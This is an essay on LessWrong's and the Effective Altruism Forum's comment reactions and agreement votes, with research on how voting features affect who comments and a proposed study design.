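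On 28 May, Ruby (2023) announced in *You now can enable reacts on your own posts!* that authors could turn on reactions for the discussion under their own posts by choosing "Names-attached reactions" as the voting system in the post's options. The team also looked for suitable posts and asked their authors for permission to turn reactions on. To collect data faster, it then made reactions the default on half of a larger group of posts, and soon afterwards on all new posts. By then it had concluded that there were too few new posts and comments for an interesting comparison.

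The team released the first draft of inline reactions on 6 June in a single thread. An author who had switched on reactions for a recent post called them the coolest feature they had seen in discussion software in many years.

The set of reactions, which the team calls the palette, kept changing. Ruby warned that the team might reword reactions that people had already used, such as by changing "Roll to disbelieve" to "Skeptical". Someone's name could then appear beside a slightly different opinion from the one they had clicked. The team promised to try not to reword reactions often.

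### How a reaction works

To react to a whole comment, a reader opens the palette and clicks an icon. Other readers can add their names to the reaction, and anyone who hovers over the icon can see who has reacted. There are no strong reactions, so a newcomer's reaction counts as much as one from someone with 100,000 karma. The developers planned to require a minimum karma for some uses of the feature, but set it to zero in the first thread.

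In that first version, readers could also oppose a reaction. If at least as many people opposed it as supported it, the icon disappeared until a reader moved the mouse over the row of reactions. For example, if four readers marked a comment "Missed the point", it took four opponents to hide the icon. Opponents' names also appear in the list, and opposing a reaction doesn't affect anyone's karma.

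Several users found the option to oppose a reaction confusing. One pointed out that a person who opposes "Concrete" is only disputing someone else's use of the label, not calling the comment vague. This user wanted each reaction to have a near-opposite, so that readers could choose the one they meant. A developer largely agreed, but an earlier design that gave every reaction a positive and a negative end had ruled out too many useful reactions. The team kept opposition as a way to correct mistaken reactions and expected people to use it rarely. That makes sense for a label such as "Missed the point", which, unlike a heart, makes a claim that can be wrong.

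To leave an inline reaction, a reader first selects some words in a comment, then clicks a button that appears to the right and chooses from the same palette. When anyone moves the mouse over the comment, a dotted line appears under those words, and the matching icon at the bottom of the comment has a dotted outline. Moving the mouse over the icon highlights the words in green. In the first draft, readers could endorse someone else's inline reaction but couldn't oppose it, because the developers found opposition much harder to design.

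These signs are easy to miss. In a long comment, a reader may see an underlined sentence while the icon is a full screen further down. Rana Dexsin wrote in *Rana Dexsin's Shortform* about knowing that both types of reaction existed but learning only later that the dotted outline marked a reaction to part of the text. Another user was surprised that this hadn't been obvious, but someone else in the thread conceded that the design should make it much clearer. A reader who overlooks the outline will take an objection to one sentence as a judgement on the entire comment, which is the mistake inline reactions are supposed to prevent.

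### The critical part of the palette

By November 2026, the palette had 63 reactions, according to *LessWrong reacts*, a list for people who also want to use the icons on Telegram, Discord or Slack. Many are friendly, such as "Nice Scholarship!" and "Question Answered". These are some of the ones that a reader can use to criticise a comment or the way its author is arguing:

| Reaction | What the reader means by it |
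|---|---|
| Disagree | No further explanation |
| Weak Argument | The reasoning is poor |
| Missed the point | The comment misses what someone believes or was trying to explain |
| Misunderstands position? | The comment seems to get the view it attacks wrong |
| Difficult to Parse | The reader had trouble reading it |
| Examples? | The reader would like specific cases |
| Why? / Citation? | The reader wants a reason or a source |
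| Nitpick | The point seems fairly unimportant |
| Soldier Mindset | The writer seems to be fighting for a side |
| Too Sneering? | There is too much contempt for the amount of real criticism |
| Smells like LLM | A language model could have written it |

Reaction labels were harsher in 2023. The early palettes included "Wrong", "Obtuse", "Muddled" and "Strawman", none of which is on the 2026 list. One user argued that a reaction should report a personal impression, such as finding a comment overcomplicated, because nobody can dispute it. The user considered "Wrong" a claim about the world, which should be made in a written reply that others can answer. Another user suggested replacing "Muddled" with something closer to "this was hard for me to see". The current label "Difficult to Parse" has roughly that meaning, and several of the other critical labels now end in a question mark.

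Milder labels can still mislead readers. One reader took "Missed the point" to mean "I can't see the point of this comment", when it means that the writer misunderstood someone. The label and its explanation are both still in use, but readers see the explanation only if they hover over the label.

The reaction "I checked, it's false" was for people who had looked up sources or tested a claim. One user who had seen it in use guessed that in at least a third of cases people were simply disagreeing. Its description set a stricter standard than the "true" button Sabien had wanted, but many people apparently ignored it. The reaction is also no longer in the palette.

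Nine of the reactions on the 2026 list are probabilities, ranging from less than 1 percent to at least 99 percent. The team added probabilities in 2023, when it removed reactions that people rarely used or seemed confused by. It expected readers to attach the probabilities mainly to selected passages. They improve on "disagree" because they show how unlikely a reader thinks a claim is. A reader who gives a claim a 40 percent chance of being true and one who gives it less than 1 percent would both click "disagree", although one more experiment could easily change the first reader's mind.

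### One disputed claim among three

The earlier example was a post about a training method that stops a language model from lying. A critic replies in three sentences that some of the test questions were in the training data, that this leak explains the entire improvement, and that the author should repeat the test with new questions.

Six readers, each with a vote weight of 1, accept the first and third claims but reject the second, because the model also improved on questions that weren't in the training data. If they can only cast an agreement vote, three click "disagree" because they reject one claim, and the other three click "agree" because they accept most of the claims. With inline reactions, one reader selects the second sentence and marks it "Disagree", and the other five add their names.

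| | Agreement vote | Inline reaction |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic sees | A score of 0 | Six names attached to the second sentence |
| Which claim readers dispute | Unknown | The second |
| Who disputes it | Unknown | Six people the critic can ask |
| Why they dispute it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whether they accept the other claims | Unknown | Unknown, unless they mark those too |

A critic and a post's author who see only the agreement score of 0 might both conclude that readers are divided over whether the questions leaked at all, and the author could then feel entitled to ignore the accusation. That is harder to do when six named readers have reacted to the second sentence specifically. The author can see that the leak is still a problem they should deal with, and the critic can see which claim to defend or withdraw.

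Nobody has marked the first sentence, perhaps because all six readers accept it or because none of them has checked it. A seventh reader who wrote "it also improved on the questions that didn't leak" would help the critic more than the six reactions combined.

### Whether a click replaces a written objection

That seventh reader is the main reason some users opposed reactions. The argument began with the agreement vote. In June 2022, one user said they liked having no "disagree" button because they had to write a comment when they disagreed, which made them work out what exactly they disagreed with. They also thought this was fairer to the other person, who had taken the trouble to write. They suspected that clicking a button would satisfy the emotional part of them.

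A user in the May 2023 thread made much the same case against reactions. They liked LessWrong because it is full of text and people write in complete sentences. They guessed that a reaction carries about five bits of information, enough to pick one of 32 options, and feared that the site could become much worse if reactions replaced some comments. The palette has since nearly doubled to 63 reactions, which adds only about one bit.

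Lauren Maria, in *Lauren Maria's Shortform*, raised the same objection as a newcomer to the Effective Altruism Forum, asking whether it was really so difficult to reply and explain why you disagree. Someone answered that popular posts can attract hundreds of comments, so readers need votes to bring the best ones to the top. This is a good defence of karma votes on comments, but not of the "disagree" button, which doesn't affect the order of comments.

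A better defence of reactions is that most people who react would never have written a reply. Someone who receives a comment may feel pressure to answer it, and its writer may then feel obliged to continue the discussion. One user with experience of Slack, a workplace chat service, observed that reactions avoid this pressure because nobody can easily reply to them. When LessWrong users complained about unexplained downvotes, the team saw reactions as something between a downvote and a comment. A reader with only thirty seconds can use one to mark the sentence that seems wrong.

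Both effects can happen in the same thread. Suppose ten readers notice the same flaw in a comment. Without reactions, two explain it in replies and eight keep quiet. With reactions, five of those eight mark the faulty sentence. If one of the two writers also reacts instead of replying, the author gets six reactions and one explanation, which is probably better than before. If both do, the author gets seven reactions and no explanation. Once one person has explained a flaw properly, further explanations add little, so the loss is serious mainly when reactions replace the first explanation.

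One user was annoyed the first time they noticed a reaction on their own comment. The reaction was "I checked, it's false", which the user called a "low effort frowny-face stamp" and found much less useful than a reply. But the user admitted not knowing whether they would otherwise have received a reply or just a downvote. A developer answered that people tend to compare reactions with an ideal world in which someone writes a thoughtful response, when most readers are too busy to write one. The developer preferred inline reactions because they at least identify the problem sentence, and added that a commenter can reply under their own comment and mention the person who reacted, which notifies them.

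Reactions for ending a conversation in 2023 included "Not planning to respond" and "I already addressed this". One user compared clicking the second under someone's long paragraph to texting "ok" in answer to a long message. Another said that they sometimes had to tell people such things in long threads, because they were too far apart and it was kinder to stop. The 2026 palette has a gentler "Bowing Out", which includes a goodbye, but it also has "Already addressed", which an author can use to dismiss a critic who has found a real gap in the post. A user in 2023 suggested requiring people who click it to select the passage where they addressed the point. This would take an honest author a few seconds and make the reaction much harder to misuse.

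Before the rollout, one user listed five possible outcomes. The worst was that commenting would come to seem abnormal and people would lose interest in the site, and the best was that people would start by clicking a reaction and go on to join discussions they would otherwise have skipped. The user couldn't tell which outcome was most likely but tentatively supported a trial, because any serious harm would take a long time to develop.

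### Names, pressure and mockery

The developer who introduced reactions found a list of respected names more motivating than a high karma score. Criticism from people the developer didn't respect also hurt less than a low score. At least one user's experience was the opposite. Another worried that criticism from a specific person would be harder to ignore than a downvote, and that praise would be tempting to check again and again. For someone who already struggled with this, the user wrote, it was like putting "a bottle of wine on my nightstand".

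Showing names also puts pressure on the people who react. A junior researcher may hesitate to attach "Weak Argument" to a comment by someone who could one day hire them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user recalled others' fears that what they said there in good faith could harm them professionally, and asked the forum to keep an anonymous way to disagree. LessWrong also kept one, the agreement vote, but it applies to the whole comment and doesn't let readers say what is wrong with it, so they can only object more specifically under their names.

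The names help other readers. If three people who work on interpretability mark the same sentence "Disagree", a reader who recognises them can give that more weight than any agreement score. The names are less useful to outsiders, who don't recognise them, and may lead insiders to side with whoever is famous.

A few people worried about what others would read into their silence. One avoided reactions on social media altogether so that nobody could draw conclusions from a missing one. The Slack user had rarely seen anyone do so.

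One user pointed out that a bad reaction appears as prominently as a good one, whereas readers can downvote a bad reply so that it sinks down the page. The user was thinking of the laugh icon, which people could use to mock a comment they strongly disagree with. Opposing the reaction was a weak remedy, because if five people laugh at an unpopular critic, five others have to defend the critic under their own names before the icon disappears. The laugh was still in the palette in 2026, labelled "Haha!" with no description of how to use it.

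Another user wanted to keep some unpleasant opinions out of the reaction palette. People who have to write out a rude remark may soften or explain it, and some won't bother. Someone else disagreed, arguing that newcomers sometimes miss the point badly and that a quick, blunt signal helps keep up the site's standards. The first user replied that a neutral icon would be enough for that. This seems right, especially since people willing to accept correction don't need it to be harsh.

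Reactions can also influence people who are only reading. One LessWrong user felt "somewhat assaulted" when other people's opinions stood out in a comment section before the user had formed their own. In the discussion of the original proposal, someone had suggested letting readers hide existing reactions until they reacted themselves or asked to see them.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's smaller set

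In July 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum introduced its own reactions to comments, using a much smaller set than LessWrong's and combining it with agreement voting. Agreeing and disagreeing remained anonymous, while all other reactions showed users' names. The developers wanted to make positive feedback easier to give, and one user was glad that they were keeping things simpler than LessWrong. Another would have liked an icon for confusion, so that writers could see when to clarify a comment.

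Supporters can put their names to their thanks for a critic there, while opponents can object anonymously. Anonymity protects people who fear for their careers, but it means the critic can't ask them to explain their objections. One user wanted named reactions for good and bad arguments, so that authors wouldn't feel criticised by anonymous strangers with no hope of learning why. LessWrong's reactions include both, as "Strong Argument" and "Weak Argument".

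When someone suggested reactions to individual paragraphs, the forum's team asked for an example of a site that did them well and wondered whether they would be worth the clutter.

### Posts and phones

At first, LessWrong's reactions worked only on comments and were hard to use on a phone, because selecting a phrase and hovering over icons are easier with a mouse. Ruby called a mobile version a large design challenge that the team would take on if reactions seemed likely to become permanent, and recommended using a desktop computer in the meantime.

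The Effective Altruism Forum launched reactions on comments and added them to posts two months later. One user asked for a general "disagree" reaction on posts, so that readers would stop using karma downvotes to express disagreement. The forum's team promised to try a clearly negative reaction.

Neil Warren asked for something similar in *Neil Warren's Shortform* on LessWrong, after often getting many upvotes or downvotes on posts without knowing why. He proposed a small menu that would offer a few basic reasons whenever someone cast a strong vote on a post, with the choice visible only to the author. A LessWrong team member had already suggested a public version for strong upvotes, which would open the reaction palette and encourage the voter to pick at least one. Warren's private menu would spare authors a public pile-on, but other readers wouldn't learn that anyone had found a fault in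 the post.

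## Evidence on how votes and reactions change who comments

LessWrong users who argued about votes and reactions relied mostly on what they had noticed in themselves and in a few threads. Researchers have tested similar features elsewhere, with far more people or with control groups. Most of their subjects were news site readers, who have less reason than alignment researchers to care what others in a thread think of them.

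### A random first vote

A comment may have a high score because it is good or because readers copied earlier votes. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor separated these two causes by adding votes at random on a news-aggregation site similar to Reddit, which they could not name for legal reasons. MIT News reported in August 2013 that the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments.

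The next person to see a comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it if researchers had given it a fake upvote. The effect lasted, and these comments ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average.

Some readers followed the fake downvotes, but others responded with upvotes, and in the long run the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that he and his colleagues found little evidence that the fake upvotes had merely attracted people who vote positively anyway. Both kinds of fake vote drew more voters, but the proportion of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, so at least some people seem to have changed their opinion of the comment.

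This is good evidence for TurnTrout's proposal to hide LessWrong's scores for the first hour. If an early upvote attracts more upvotes, a critic whose friends happen to be online has an advantage unrelated to the criticism. A LessWrong user had already raised the experiment in a post called *Meta*, arguing that people so interested in bias should know about the biases their karma system creates. The user had once opposed comment scores but mostly changed their mind after seeing how well LessWrong used them.

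Downvotes are harder to correct on LessWrong, so the result is less reassuring for unpopular critics than it looks. A strong downvote from someone with 12,000 karma takes away 9 points, and nine newcomers would have to upvote the comment to restore them. The comment also moves down the page, where fewer people will see it and upvote it. A critic who has just joined has few friends on the site, and friends seem to matter for the correction. Duncan Watts, who had done earlier experiments on social influence, described it as "friends" stepping in, and Muchnik and colleagues found that it mattered whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

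Herding also varied by subject, appearing under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether subjectivity or emotion explained the difference, but the experiment could not settle this. An argument over a bug in an alignment experiment probably belongs with IT, while one over whether AI will kill everyone is closer to politics.

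On political subjects, readers may also have made up their minds before they see a score. *Political Predispositions not Popularity* (Pedersen et al., 2024) examines why people like and comment on political news on social media, and its title suggests that readers' existing views matter more than a post's popularity. If the same is true of LessWrong's most divided threads, hiding the scores would help critics less than the 2013 experiment suggests.

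The experiment had only one score, so it can't show what happens when readers see karma and agreement side by side. They might copy each number separately, or they might also add karma when they see a high agreement score. The second possibility would be another reason the two scores tend to move together. LessWrong could test it by adding a random agreement vote to some new comments and tracking those comments' karma, though users might well object to fake votes.

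### What downvoted people do next

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), Justin Cheng, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jure Leskovec found that people wrote more, not less, after a bad reception. They had complete records from the comment sections of CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. Between March 2012 and August 2013, 1.8 million users cast 140 million votes on 42 million comments.

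Since the researchers couldn't hand out votes at random, they looked for pairs of similar comments that readers had treated very differently. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and matched comments with almost the same prediction. The two authors also had to have similar records, including how many comments they had written and how well readers had received them. On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs. To study activity, the researchers also matched people who had been posting equally often, and then followed each person's next three comments:

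| Feedback on the first comment | Change in how often its author posted |
|---|---|
| Negative | 30 percent more |
| Positive | 20 percent more |
| None | 15 percent less |

People who got no feedback were also the most likely to leave the site, and those who got negative feedback were the least likely. The finding about leaving is weaker because the researchers could not check how likely each person had been to leave beforehand.

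If critics on LessWrong react in the same way, they are more likely to leave when ignored than when downvoted. This is a stronger argument for having some feedback of this kind than for choosing agreement votes or reactions in particular. A critic who gets three "disagree" votes knows that somebody has read the comment, and one who gets a named reaction also knows who. The Alignment Forum's rule may also drive critics away, since those whose comments nobody promotes get no response from people who read only the Forum.

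The predicted quality of downvoted users' later comments fell on all four news sites, while praise had no consistent effect on quality. People also downvoted others more in the week after their own comments were received badly. Cheng and colleagues suggested that ignoring bad comments might work better than punishing them. LessWrong's rate limits also address this problem, but they restrict critics who were downvoted despite being right.

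The researchers counted feedback as negative if a comment's share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for its site, among comments with at least ten votes. Only about a tenth of comments on the news sites had that many votes. The cut-off was about 73 percent upvotes on CNN and 96 percent on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 95 upvotes and 5 downvotes counted as badly received. Few people would stop writing over feedback like that, and a LessWrong critic at −15 is in a very different position.

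The matching was also rough. When the researchers asked people to rate 171 comments without knowing who wrote them, the model's predictions explained a quarter of the variation in their ratings, twice as much as the actual votes did. One comment in a pair could still easily be ruder or less accurate than the other. The model used only words and pairs of words, so it couldn't detect whether a critic had misread an alignment paper.

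Some of the extra comments may have come from people defending themselves in a quarrel. The researchers didn't think quarrels could explain everything, because the changes carried over into other threads and mostly different people voted on each new comment. On LessWrong, a critic who returns to the same thread to answer objections may be doing what the site needs, but comment counts don't distinguish this from a flame war.

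A bad reception also seemed to affect how readers judged the same person's later comments. On CNN, a downvoted author's later comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from their wording. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the model's errors may account for part of this gap. If LessWrong readers hold one bad comment against its author, clicking "disagree" without downvoting the comment's karma might also protect the author's next few comments, but it might not, since the disagreement is just as visible.

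In a separate test from the same study, 66 paid volunteers rated how they would feel about getting various numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The share of upvotes explained 92 percent of the variation in their average ratings. The difference between upvotes and downvotes explained 88 percent, and the number of upvotes alone explained only 41 percent. People therefore seem to care a lot about how many downvotes they get relative to upvotes, which GreaterWrong's ratio shows but LessWrong's weighted sum often doesn't.

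Adding up the votes hides the most disagreement when readers are evenly split. On the news sites, voters also divided most clearly into camps when they were evenly split, with people on each side voting for one another and rarely voting on the other side's comments. A LessWrong critic who sees an agreement score of 0 may think readers are indifferent when the thread is at its most polarised.

News readers also have little reason to respect the strangers who downvote them. Cheng and colleagues thought feedback might have more effect when it comes from someone the author trusts. On the Alignment Forum, a few downvotes might come from the only other people working on the same problem, and a junior researcher could easily stop commenting as a result. The news data don't rule this out.

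### The word on the button

After the January 2022 trial, LessWrong users argued over how the words "true", "agree" and "hits the mark" would affect what people do. *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, by Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, tested a simpler version of the question by changing one word. According to their 2013 report for the Center for Media Engagement, 780 American internet users each read a news article about either a Michigan law that let employees keep their jobs without paying union dues or a Republican lesbian.

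Each article had eight comments below it, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. Every reader saw the same comments with the same numbers beside them, but a third of the readers had a "Like" button, a third had "Recommend" and a third had "Respect". The researchers recorded each reader's clicks.

People mostly clicked on comments they agreed with. Under the Michigan article, the label changed how strongly they did so for the right-leaning comments. The researchers' regression measures the link between a reader's opinion of such laws and that reader's clicks on comments supporting them. A higher number means more partisan clicking:

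| Button | Link between opinion and clicks |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.69 |
| Recommend | 0.36 |
| Respect | 0.22 |

The link was about a third as strong with "Respect" as with "Like", and people who opposed the law clicked more often on comments defending it when the button said "Respect". The difference between "Recommend" and "Like" was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The label made no difference for the left-leaning comments under the same article.

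The pattern was different for the other article. Whatever their own views, readers clicked an average of 1.02 times on the comments favouring gay rights when the button was "Like", 1.13 times when it was "Recommend" and 1.69 times when it was "Respect". Supporters of gay rights were also more willing to click "Respect" on comments opposing them, though the evidence that it got more clicks than "Like" was fairly weak. The UT News headline, *‘Respect’ Button is Better for Democracy Than ‘Like’ Button, Study Finds*, was a bold claim to base on an experiment in which people spent an average of 130 seconds with the comments.

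The results do support the idea behind splitting karma from agreement, that people will reward a comment they disagree with if the button lets them. This is harder with a single button because people click it for different reasons. In 2012, the researchers asked 123 people who had clicked "Like" or "Recommend" on a news or opinion site why they had done it. Some wanted to share information, others to mark something as good, and others to show that they agreed. LessWrong's karma vote has the same problem, and the 2022 split created a separate button only for agreement.

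Calling the karma vote "respect" might therefore help even with an agreement vote beside it. But each person in the experiment had only one button. A reader who disliked a comment could click "Respect" or do nothing, while a LessWrong reader can downvote, click "disagree", or both. An unpopular critic most needs to know how often people stop downvoting once they have another way to object, and the experiment can't show this.

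The experiment supports the team's concern about how reactions are worded. If changing "Like" to "Respect" can alter who gets credit for a comment, changing "Wrong" to something milder may alter who gets criticised. However, the experiment didn't test critical labels or show names beside clicks. The researchers also didn't follow the commenters, so they couldn't tell whether being respected by opponents makes people write again.

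### The missing commenters on LessWrong

In November 2026, LessWrong users were arguing about why the site seemed to be in decline. In *No comment* (2026), published on the 20th, the user DirectedEvolution listed explanations that others had offered. They had suggested that the community had grown older, that writers had moved to the newsletter platform Substack, and that readers could turn to AI chatbots or LessWrong's own old posts. They had also suggested that LessWrong's ideas had spread so widely that people no longer needed to visit, and that the AI boom had brought in newcomers who cared about AI but not about rationality.

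DirectedEvolution suspected that all of these were partly true but thought the site had mainly lost engaged readers, and argued that its top authors comment less on one another's posts than they once did. DirectedEvolution was comparing the site with early LessWrong and two blogs from the same community, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong, and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. On this view, amateurs keep writing because they feel part of a conversation with people they want to influence, and money doesn't replace that. Readers had paid DirectedEvolution to write posts but were usually disappointed with the results, which helped end DirectedEvolution's own period of writing for the site.

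This agrees with the news-site finding that people gradually leave when nobody responds. It also suggests a risk with reactions. If a well-known author used to write "I think this is right, but have you considered…" and now clicks "Strong Argument", the post's author gets recognition but no conversation. Reactions show who left them, so anyone testing the theory could count them alongside comments. If top authors' reactions to one another had risen as their comments fell, they would still be reading one another's work, and the problem would be how they respond. If both had fallen, lost interest would be the better explanation.

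Other users had the same impression. *sunwillrise's shortform* listed prominent people who had become less active. Yudkowsky and Alexander were down to an occasional comment every three months or so, and TurnTrout mostly spent time elsewhere. sunwillrise worried that without regular, pointed criticism, comment sections would turn into applause. However, a list of people who have left will look discouraging because it omits those who have arrived. The list also includes Roko for commenting less than "more than a decade ago", which was long before users could vote to disagree.

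Comments between top authors can also decline because the site grows. Suppose a group of top authors publishes 20 posts a month, and each member comments on 20 posts chosen at random from the whole site. If LessWrong publishes 100 posts a month, an average of four of each member's 20 comments go to the group's posts. If it publishes 500, fewer than one does, a drop of four fifths, even though each member comments as much as before. Real authors don't choose at random and can seek out old friends' posts, but that takes more effort on a bigger site.

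The subjects that readers reward have also changed. In *Rats just wanna have fun* (2026), DirectedEvolution used the AI coding tool Claude Code to look for patterns in LessWrong's posts, and found that early readers favoured philosophy, statistics, study advice and dense technical subjects. In recent years, posts about AI, existential risk and health had earned more karma. An author who became known for writing about statistics may now find fewer posts worth answering, regardless of how voting works.

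The same analysis found that a post's author helps explain its karma considerably more than its style or subject does. This is probably partly because some people write better posts and partly because some benefit from their reputation, as the downvoted commenters on CNN may have suffered from theirs. Only an experiment that hid authors' names could show how much each matters. The difference is important for criticism because a critic without a reputation can improve an argument but can't use someone else's reputation to support it.

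Moderation keeps other people from commenting. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) wrote that she read the site that November but decided not to respond to anything, because she expected her replies to wait in the moderators' queue for over a week. She first published her complaint on another forum, where she was more confident of getting criticism. LessWrong then approved it, which she admitted rather undermined her argument. But the replies she decided not to write have no votes, so a study of what happens to comments after they appear would miss them.

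She had also liked reading Said Achmiz, a frequent critic whom LessWrong had since banned. Several top authors had complained about his comments and given them as a reason for not posting. The ban removed a lot of criticism and may have encouraged other people to write. A count of critical comments before and after the ban would show the loss immediately, but any gain would appear only slowly.

### Why earlier and later years are hard to compare

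Comparing the number of critics on LessWrong before and after each feature appeared wouldn't isolate that feature's effect, even with a perfect record of who stopped commenting, because too much else changed around the same time. Public interest in AI took off in the winter after agreement votes arrived and brought a wave of newcomers. The team responded in 2023 with tighter moderation and rate limits, and launched reactions in the same year.

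Newcomers can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. In this invented example, a new button makes both regulars and newcomers slightly more willing to criticise a post:

| | Before: people | Before: critics | After: people | After: critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 800 | 240 (30%) | 800 | 256 (32%) |
| Newcomers | 200 | 10 (5%) | 1,200 | 84 (7%) |
| **Everyone** | **1,000** | **250 (25%)** | **2,000** | **340 (17%)** |

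The share of critics rises by 2 percentage points in each group but falls by 8 overall, because most users are now newcomers, who are less likely to be critics. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the button had discouraged criticism.

Counting only regulars would avoid that mistake but introduce survivorship bias. The site didn't drive away the people who still comment in 2026, so we can learn little from their habits about a critic who gave up in 2023.

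Comment sections also change for reasons that have nothing to do with votes. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, an essay about the readers of Alexander's blogs, plotted how many comments his posts received each month and found that the number changed massively in 2016 and again in 2021. Both changes came before LessWrong, which shares many readers with his blogs, introduced separate agreement votes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, activity fell after a surge of discussion about FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded effective altruist causes. The forum's team found that technical changes that had seemed sure to work barely helped.

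Even an accurate count of comments would miss some criticism. LessWrong's team encourages people with strong objections to turn them into posts, where more readers will see them. At least two alignment researchers moved an argument to private messages, which allows a franker discussion but excludes everyone else.

### Threads from June 2022

The launch of agreement votes allows a much fairer comparison, because only new threads got them. In the days after 24 June 2022, the same person could comment on threads with and without agreement votes on the same day, with the same moderators and the same news.

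A researcher could compare posts from the two weeks before the switch with posts from the two weeks after it, using the comments from each post's first three days. They would have to leave out the announcement, since people went there to talk about voting, and the threads from the earlier trials. Yudkowsky's long post on the danger of extinction, still recent at the launch, could also distort the results if it fell inside the window.

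People who couldn't see the scores or authors' names would then mark which comments disputed the post. The researcher couldn't use karma to identify these comments, because the switch may have changed what a karma vote means. The researcher could then count how many different people criticised each post, how many of them were new, and how many came back to the thread after someone disagreed with them.

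The Effective Altruism Forum, which shared many users with LessWrong but had no agreement votes until that September, would make a useful control group. Suppose the share of critics who came back changed like this:

| | Two weeks before | Two weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Effective Altruism Forum | 41% | 43% | +2 points |
| **Difference** | | | **+4 points** |

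If whatever raised the figure on the Effective Altruism Forum had the same effect on LessWrong, the agreement vote accounts for the remaining 4 points. That assumption could fail if, for instance, a bitter argument broke out on only one of the sites. Checking whether the two sites' figures had moved together in the preceding months would help test it.

The bigger obstacle is sample size. With 150 critics in each of LessWrong's two groups, the margin of error on its 6-point rise would be about plus or minus 11 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. A researcher would need roughly 2,400 critics in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 44 percent, even without the second forum. A longer window would include more critics, but extending it past the autumn would also include the newcomers that the comparison is meant to avoid.

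Habits would also distort the result. Someone who had just learned to click "disagree" in new threads might stop downvoting wrong comments in the old ones, which would make the two kinds of thread look more alike than they should. Others would try a new button for a week and then forget it. The comparison would also miss slower effects, such as a critic staying for years because their first few comments went well.

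The 2023 trial of reactions on half of a group of posts also had too little data, but LessWrong now has more visitors. Without faking any votes, it could collect far more data by leaving agreement votes or reactions off a random tenth of new threads for a year.

Members-only commenting has no earlier period to compare, but a researcher could compare each Alignment Forum thread with its fuller LessWrong version to measure what the Forum's readers miss. Suppose a post has 12 comments on LessWrong, four of which dispute its main claim, and only five of the 12 appear on the Alignment Forum, including one of the four objections. A reader there sees 42 percent of the comments but only 25 percent of the objections. Repeating the count for a few hundred posts, and noting how long each promoted objection took to appear on the Forum, would show whether promotion favours comments that don't dispute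 the post. Comparing the results for posts from before and after August 2021 would give some idea of whether the submission queue helped.
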